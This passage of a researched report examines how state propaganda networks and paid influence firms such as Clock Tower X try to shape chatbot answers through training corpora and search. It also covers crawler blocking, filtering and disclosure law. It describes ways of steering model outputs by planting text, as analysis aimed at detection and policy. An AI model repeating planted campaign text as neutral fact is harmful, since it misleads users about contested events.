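Some developers have started to remove this material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. The developers excluded the Pravda network and other domains restricted under EU sanctions. They found a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topics and dropped those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

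Filtering by topic catches propaganda that has spread to unlisted sites, but it also removes what independent Russian journalists and historians wrote about the same subjects. If the model still learns about the war from text in other languages, the loss may be small. The model's benchmarks covered grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so they didn't measure how the filter changed its answers about Russia.

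A developer also can't assume that a model made for one country will reject another country's propaganda. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open-weight models that different teams had fine-tuned from the same base model for different language communities. The models answered questions in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed wartime narratives, such as the denial of the killings in Bucha. When the questions were in Russian, the model made for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, while the one made for Russian speakers rejected it most firmly. Because the models share a base, the later training must have caused the difference. With so few models, the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

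### Israel's contract for "GPT framing"

Researchers have to infer the Pravda network's aim from its websites, but the aim of a campaign funded by Israel is on record, because US law requires firms that do political work for foreign governments to file their contracts with the Justice Department. In September 2025, Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered to work for Israel. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reports that the firm was to provide websites and content to deliver "GPT framing results". Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of a think tank critical of US foreign policy, gives the full phrase as "GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

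The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that Parscale acknowledged using the websites to influence search results and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said it was "ethical and critical" to make sure that AI systems have accurate information.

It is unclear how much of the money goes towards chatbots. The original contract was worth $6 million and also called for social media content aimed at young people, with at least 50 million views a month. The Intercept (2026) found that Clock Tower X had received more than $15 million by the time of a May 2026 filing. In a June filing, Clock Tower X (2026) listed payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in total. It described them as "digital advertising" for a campaign against antisemitism and did not mention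 chatbots.

The firm has set up at least 11 websites. One covers the benefits of the US alliance with Israel, another covers Israeli technology, and two present themselves as fact-checkers. *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the sites began publishing articles supporting the war within days of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. Some of the articles said that Iranians had celebrated the strikes.

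Unlike the Pravda sites, these disclose who is behind them. An article that Clock Tower X filed in February 2026, for example, carries a notice that the firm distributes it "on behalf of the State of Israel". A chatbot that repeats the article's argument may omit the notice.

There is no public evidence so far that the sites have changed any answers. Reporters for the Washington Examiner tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite them and could not. This informal test would have missed any influence on answers that did not cite the sites. Anthropic told the newspaper that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude presents low-quality sources and tries to make them rarer. Answers on this subject are also harder to influence because thousands of news articles cover Israel and the war with Iran, while the firm's sites had published only hundreds of pages about it.

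## Who controls what models read

A government that wants chatbots to repeat its claims has to get its text past several organizations, none of which controls the whole process. A newspaper can block crawlers but cannot recall copies that were archived earlier. A developer that drops a propaganda site from its corpus may still train on the same text from other sites. The table lists who can change what reaches a model, roughly in the order they handle a page.

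| Who | What they can change | What they can see | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site owners | Whether crawlers may fetch their pages, and at what price | Visits from crawlers that identify themselves | Readers, advertisers and shareholders |
| Crawl operators | Which pages enter an archive | The whole archive, but not what developers do with it | For Common Crawl, a nonprofit board |
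| Dataset curators | Filters, duplicates and proportions | The full text of the corpus | Employers, and users who compare benchmark scores |
| Model developers | The final mixture and all post-training | Everything they train on | Investors, customers, courts and regulators |
| Operators of search indexes | The ranking and removal of pages | Queries, results and often clicks | Customers and competition authorities |
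| Governments | The legal duties of all the others | Mostly what companies publish or hand over | Courts and voters, where these are independent |

### Site owners withdraw their pages

Many site owners began blocking AI crawlers in the summer of 2023, after OpenAI announced that its crawler GPTBot would obey robots.txt. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced the change across 14,000 domains that supply the open corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the tokens in these corpora came from domains that fully blocked at least one AI organization. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest domains, the share rose within a year from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45 percent.

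A domain counted as restricted if it blocked any of seven organizations, so these figures overstate the loss to most developers. Among the largest domains in C4, those that blocked OpenAI held 25.9 percent of the tokens. The figure was 13.3 percent each for Anthropic and Common Crawl, and 4.1 percent for Meta. Terms of service that forbid crawling covered 45 percent of C4, but most crawlers ignore them.

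More recent figures depend heavily on which sites a study counts. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines the million most visited websites. *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) covers the largest news sites in the UK and the US. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) gives a figure for customers of Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites.

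| Sites | Date | What they block | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million most visited | September 2025 | GPTBot | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Thousand most visited | September 2025 | GPTBot | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Cloudflare customers | September 2026 | AI training | 17% | Rijo |
| Almost 100 top news sites | January 2026 | At least one training crawler | 79% | Tobitt |
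| Almost 100 top news sites | January 2026 | At least one crawler for live search | 71% | Tobitt |

News sites are far more likely than shops to block AI crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that just under 60 percent of the 500 largest news sites block them, compared with below 10 percent of the largest retailers. A newspaper may lose readers who get the news from a chatbot instead, while a shop gains customers if the chatbot mentions its products.

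Site owners were more tolerant of Common Crawl than of other crawlers in 2024, but that has also changed. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by the news industry standards body IPTC, 41.3 percent of sites block Common Crawl's crawler, the highest share for any crawler, compared with 38.1 percent for GPTBot. The blocking hurts academics and developers of open models most, because they rarely have their own crawler.

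Blocking a crawler does not always keep a site's text out of training data. Publishers misspell crawlers' names in robots.txt, and other sites copy their articles. If a company trains on its users' chats, a page that its chatbot fetched for a user could get into the training data even if the site blocks the company's training crawler. Some crawlers also ignore robots.txt. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare caught the search company Perplexity in August 2025 using other names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler.

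### Blocking by the network, and paid access

Cloudflare can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the website, so blocking depends less on the crawler's obedience. In July 2025, Cloudflare changed its default so that AI companies need a site owner's permission to crawl. Cloudflare (2025) reports that by that September, more than 3.8 million domains used its service to publish a no-training request in robots.txt. Since many owners never change a default, one company's settings can affect what models learn from a large part of the web.

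Google, Apple and Microsoft are harder to block because each uses a single crawler for both search and training. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that such mixed-use crawlers make up over 36 percent of crawler activity. Cloudflare had planned to block them from September 15, 2026, for customers who refused AI training, which would also have removed those customers from search results. Instead, it introduced a setting that lets the three companies' crawlers in for search and adds a no-training request to the site's robots.txt. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents this as a shared arrangement with the three companies. Rijo points out that the crawlers still fetch the pages, so keeping those pages out of training depends on the companies honouring the request. Microsoft does not expect to support it until early 2027.

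Some publishers block crawlers to sell access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among others, let in OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other popular AI crawlers. They attribute this to licensing agreements. The same newspaper can therefore have a lot of weight in one company's models and very little in another's. Cloudflare has also tried to create a market for smaller sites. It first let site owners charge crawlers for each visit, and in 2026 it began replacing this with payment for use, as Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports.

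A newspaper has a reason to withhold its archive, because it can sell access. A parents' association campaigning for free childcare wants as many people as possible to hear its case, so it has no reason to charge for its material or block anyone from reading it. The same is true of a company promoting its products or a government promoting its policies.

### Who remains when publishers leave

Waight and colleagues suspected that state media would gain weight as independent newspapers withdrew, but they did not test this. Two studies of robots.txt files provide part of the evidence. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent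 of the misinformation sites. The rate for reputable sites had been 23 percent in September 2023.

The effect on a corpus depends on the difference between the two rates. If a group of sites supplies a share $s$ of some text, and a fraction $b$ of that group withdraws along with a fraction $c$ of everyone else, the group's new share is

$$s'=\frac{s(1-b)}{s(1-b)+(1-s)(1-c)}$$

In May 2025, 3.1 percent of the misinformation sites and 48.3 percent of the reputable ones blocked Common Crawl. If misinformation had made up 5 percent of the news text before any site blocked the crawler, these blocks would raise its share to 9 percent, even with no new false articles. This assumes that sites that block the crawler have as much text as sites that don't.

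The gap between reputable and misinformation sites in blocking AI crawlers may be smaller than it appears from their robots.txt files, because some servers refuse crawlers that those files don't mention. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites refused. With another Anthropic crawler's name, the rates were 18.0 and 10.2 percent.

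It is less clear which political side gains. Using ratings of outlets' political leaning, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0 percent of neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. This would shift a corpus to the right. They also classified 15,200 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Among these, 18.5 percent of sites with a mixed audience blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3 percent of strongly left-leaning and 7.0 percent of strongly right-leaning sites, which would give more weight to partisans of both sides.

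They then looked for such a shift in FineWeb. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent, presumably counting only sites whose audience they could classify. With their blocking rates, the formula above predicts a rise to 30.4 percent. Blocking could therefore account for most of the change, but partisan sites may also have published more, and the researchers make no causal claim. Over the same period, the share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent.

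Developers can reduce the loss by training on text collected before sites blocked crawlers. More than 20 percent of the text that FineWeb-Edu collected before 2024 came from pages that now block Common Crawl. The share of FineWeb text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates as educational has also risen, from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since. But old archives contain nothing about a war or an election that began last month. For text about recent events, developers have to rely on sites that still allow crawlers, and recent events are also what propaganda networks publish about most.

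In live search, a block can change answers much sooner. Of the 50 largest news sites in Tobitt's report, 17 blocked every crawler in the analysis, including the BBC, the *New York Times*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Telegraph*. Seven sites, including Fox News, GB News, *The Independent* and *Politico*, allowed them all. Both groups are politically mixed. In Miyazaki and Hall's Japanese case, chatbots relied on a Communist Party newspaper that anyone can read, which suggests that they can come to rely on one party's publication when it stays open and its competitors do not. No one has yet trained models with and without the withdrawn journalism to compare their opinions.

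### Crawl operators, curators and developers

Common Crawl had three employees when Baack studied it. It aims to leave selection to the archive's users, but many of them treat the archive as a neutral picture of the web. Common Crawl and its users can therefore each see bias in a model as the other's responsibility. Baack recommends that Common Crawl explain its limits more clearly, open up its governance and require developers to say when they have used its data. Publishers already have some influence over Common Crawl, since the *New York Times* got it to remove the paper's articles from the archive.

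Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers correct for withdrawal by using the pattern of blocking to adjust how often they sample from each kind of site. If 58 percent of neutral outlets have left, each remaining one would have to count 2.4 times (1/0.42) to restore the group's weight. This works only if the outlets that stay resemble those that left. If the national newspapers leave and only small local papers stay, repeating the local papers won't bring back the national reporting.

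Developers have the most power over what models read in training, because they can overrule all the earlier choices and add licensed or synthetic text. Only they know the final training mixture of a commercial model. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that Waight and colleagues, in their *Nature* paper, urge developers to watch more closely what enters their training data in every language.

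### Operators of search indexes

Google can remove a page from its index within days, which also removes it from the AI answers Google builds from that index. Google's spam policies ban producing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, which describes much of what propaganda networks do. They also ban placing third-party articles on an established site to exploit its good ranking, a service GEO agencies commonly offer. These rules cover how people try to raise a page's ranking, so an honest-looking page with a false claim may break none of them.

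Publishers worry about the same power. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Google's policy on third-party articles unfairly demotes news sites that carry content from commercial partners. Such demotions can protect users from hidden advertising, but they can also reduce the income that newspapers use to pay for reporting.

Site owners have little bargaining power over how AI uses their text. Google lets them refuse AI use by blocking Google-Extended in robots.txt, but this keeps their text out of Gemini and not out of AI Overviews. To avoid AI Overviews, a publisher would have to block Googlebot and disappear from Google Search, which Tobitt notes people have called an "unenviable choice". Only 4.0 percent of the million most visited websites block Googlebot.

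### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must also respect copyright holders who have refused text and data mining in a machine-readable way, so a line in robots.txt can have legal force. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as unsettled what else counts as a machine-readable refusal and whether the copyright duty covers models trained outside the EU. The act's recitals, which explain its purpose, indicate that it does cover them. Courts can also influence what developers train on. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its model could reproduce memorized song lyrics.

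The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name their large public datasets, describe their crawlers, and list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small companies may list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains. Developers do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources, and they have to disclose very little about licensed data. The summary does not have to cover text that a model retrieves while answering, although the Commission acknowledges that this text may influence answers significantly.

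The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models released before then have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, none of them from a major developer. The rule's wording may have contributed to this poor early compliance. *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that it was unclear whether the 10 percent applied to all content together or separately to each type, such as text or images.

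California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required a similar summary since January 1, 2026. Developers must post the sources or owners of their datasets, the datasets' approximate size, whether they bought or licensed any of the data, and whether they used synthetic data. The summary can be high-level and doesn't have to list domains. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets.

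China regulates the content of training data. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from its cybersecurity standards committee, developers of public chatbots must sample each source before collecting it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful. The first category of such content is anything that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the political system. Developers may not train on information that China's internet controls block, and must combine foreign sources with domestic ones. After collection, people must check at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96 percent of them must pass. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

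The 5 percent rule can exclude much more than the forbidden text. If 6 percent of a foreign newspaper's articles criticize the Communist Party, a developer has to reject the whole paper, including its sports and science pages. State media pass easily. A Chinese model's favourable answers about China may come from rules that keep text out of its training data as well as from the amount of official text.

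The United States federal government has instead set rules for models' outputs. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It bars their developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in the outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can show compliance with documents such as its system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and test results, without disclosing its training corpus. An unintended political lean picked up from the web seems to fall outside the ban.

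Congress has considered access to training data mainly as a copyright matter. The TRAIN Act, which senators reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright holders who believe in good faith that a developer used their work demand its training records to find out. The bill would not give the public any information about the political balance of the training data.

### What a list of domains would reveal

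In CulturaX, only 12 percent of the Chinese documents with state-coordinated wording came from a known government or news domain. A developer that removed every official site on a list like the EU's would therefore still train on most of that text.

The machinery maker whose site repeats the official wording might well be on the list too, but nothing about its name suggests political text. The list would also be very long, with about 1.6 million names for the top 10 percent of C4's 15.9 million domains. It wouldn't show how often the developer repeated each site's text or how much of that text the filters removed.

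A list would be more useful for checking for a particular site. The English-language Pravda site has far more pages in Common Crawl than an ordinary domain, so it would probably be on the list of any developer that had trained on much of the site. A newspaper could use the list to check whether a company had ignored its refusal. But finding copied or reworded propaganda requires searching the text itself.

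### Proposals and objections

In Good Authority, Waight and colleagues call for greater transparency about training data. Transparency could help campaigns concentrate on the sites a developer uses, but they can already search Common Crawl and the open corpora, and can see which sites chatbots cite. Keeping commercial corpora secret mostly withholds the information from researchers who would look for the campaigns' text.

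Developers have a commercial reason to keep their training data mix secret, because they compete on their choice of data and don't want to give rivals a good mix they have paid for. The European Commission partly accepted this argument when it decided not to require developers to disclose the exact mix. Developers can also argue that publishing their filters would help attackers. Graf and colleagues' experiment is some evidence against this, because feedback from the filters did not significantly help planted comments get through. The more serious problem with secrecy is that outsiders have to take a company's word that its corpus is clean. A compromise would be to let independent auditors search the corpus under confidentiality and publish only the results, such as the share of documents that match known propaganda.

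Ceron and colleagues estimate that a developer could balance left and right in Dolma 3 by dropping 43 percent of the left-leaning documents or by repeating the right-leaning ones. But somebody has to decide what balance means. Equal numbers of documents, the split of opinion among voters and the split among experts would give three different corpora. Political labels also vary by country, since free childcare is a left-wing demand in some and settled policy in others. Balance is also a poor aim for questions of fact, where it would give false claims extra weight. Supporters can reply that the present mixture also results from choices, which people made when they designed crawlers and filters without politics in mind. Developers could at least measure the mixture against several standards and publish all the results, without claiming that any one standard is neutral.

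Developers could leave the corpus alone and correct the model in post-training, which costs far less than rebuilding a corpus. They can revise post-training when it goes wrong and publish the principles behind it, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution. A model that has read propaganda may also be better at recognizing it. However, commercial models still give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English after post-training, so the correction does not work equally well in every language. Regular tests in many languages would show where it fails. Post-training also gives a few employees of one company the final say on contested questions. One reply is that they already have this power, because the example dialogues used in post-training affect a model's opinions whether or not anyone checks them for politics.

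One proposal is to treat undisclosed generative engine optimization (GEO) as advertising. Martinez warns that paid content can influence an AI answer without the disclosure required in ordinary advertising, and proposes that companies disclose any commercial relationship that may affect a recommendation. Some of the law already exists. For example, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews, including those written by AI, since October 2024. If GEO were treated as advertising, and the parents' association paid an agency to place articles about childcare, the articles would have to carry a notice.

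However, a notice on the page may never reach the chatbot's user, as with Clock Tower X's labelled articles. The duty would therefore also have to cover the company that runs the chatbot, which could pass on any notice it finds. Covert campaigns would still go unlabelled. Lawmakers would also have to decide where ordinary editing ends, since nearly every organization wants its website to be found. Martinez advises against an official list of permitted GEO formats because it would soon be out of date, and instead recommends rules on truthfulness, disclosure and the right to challenge a wrong attribution.
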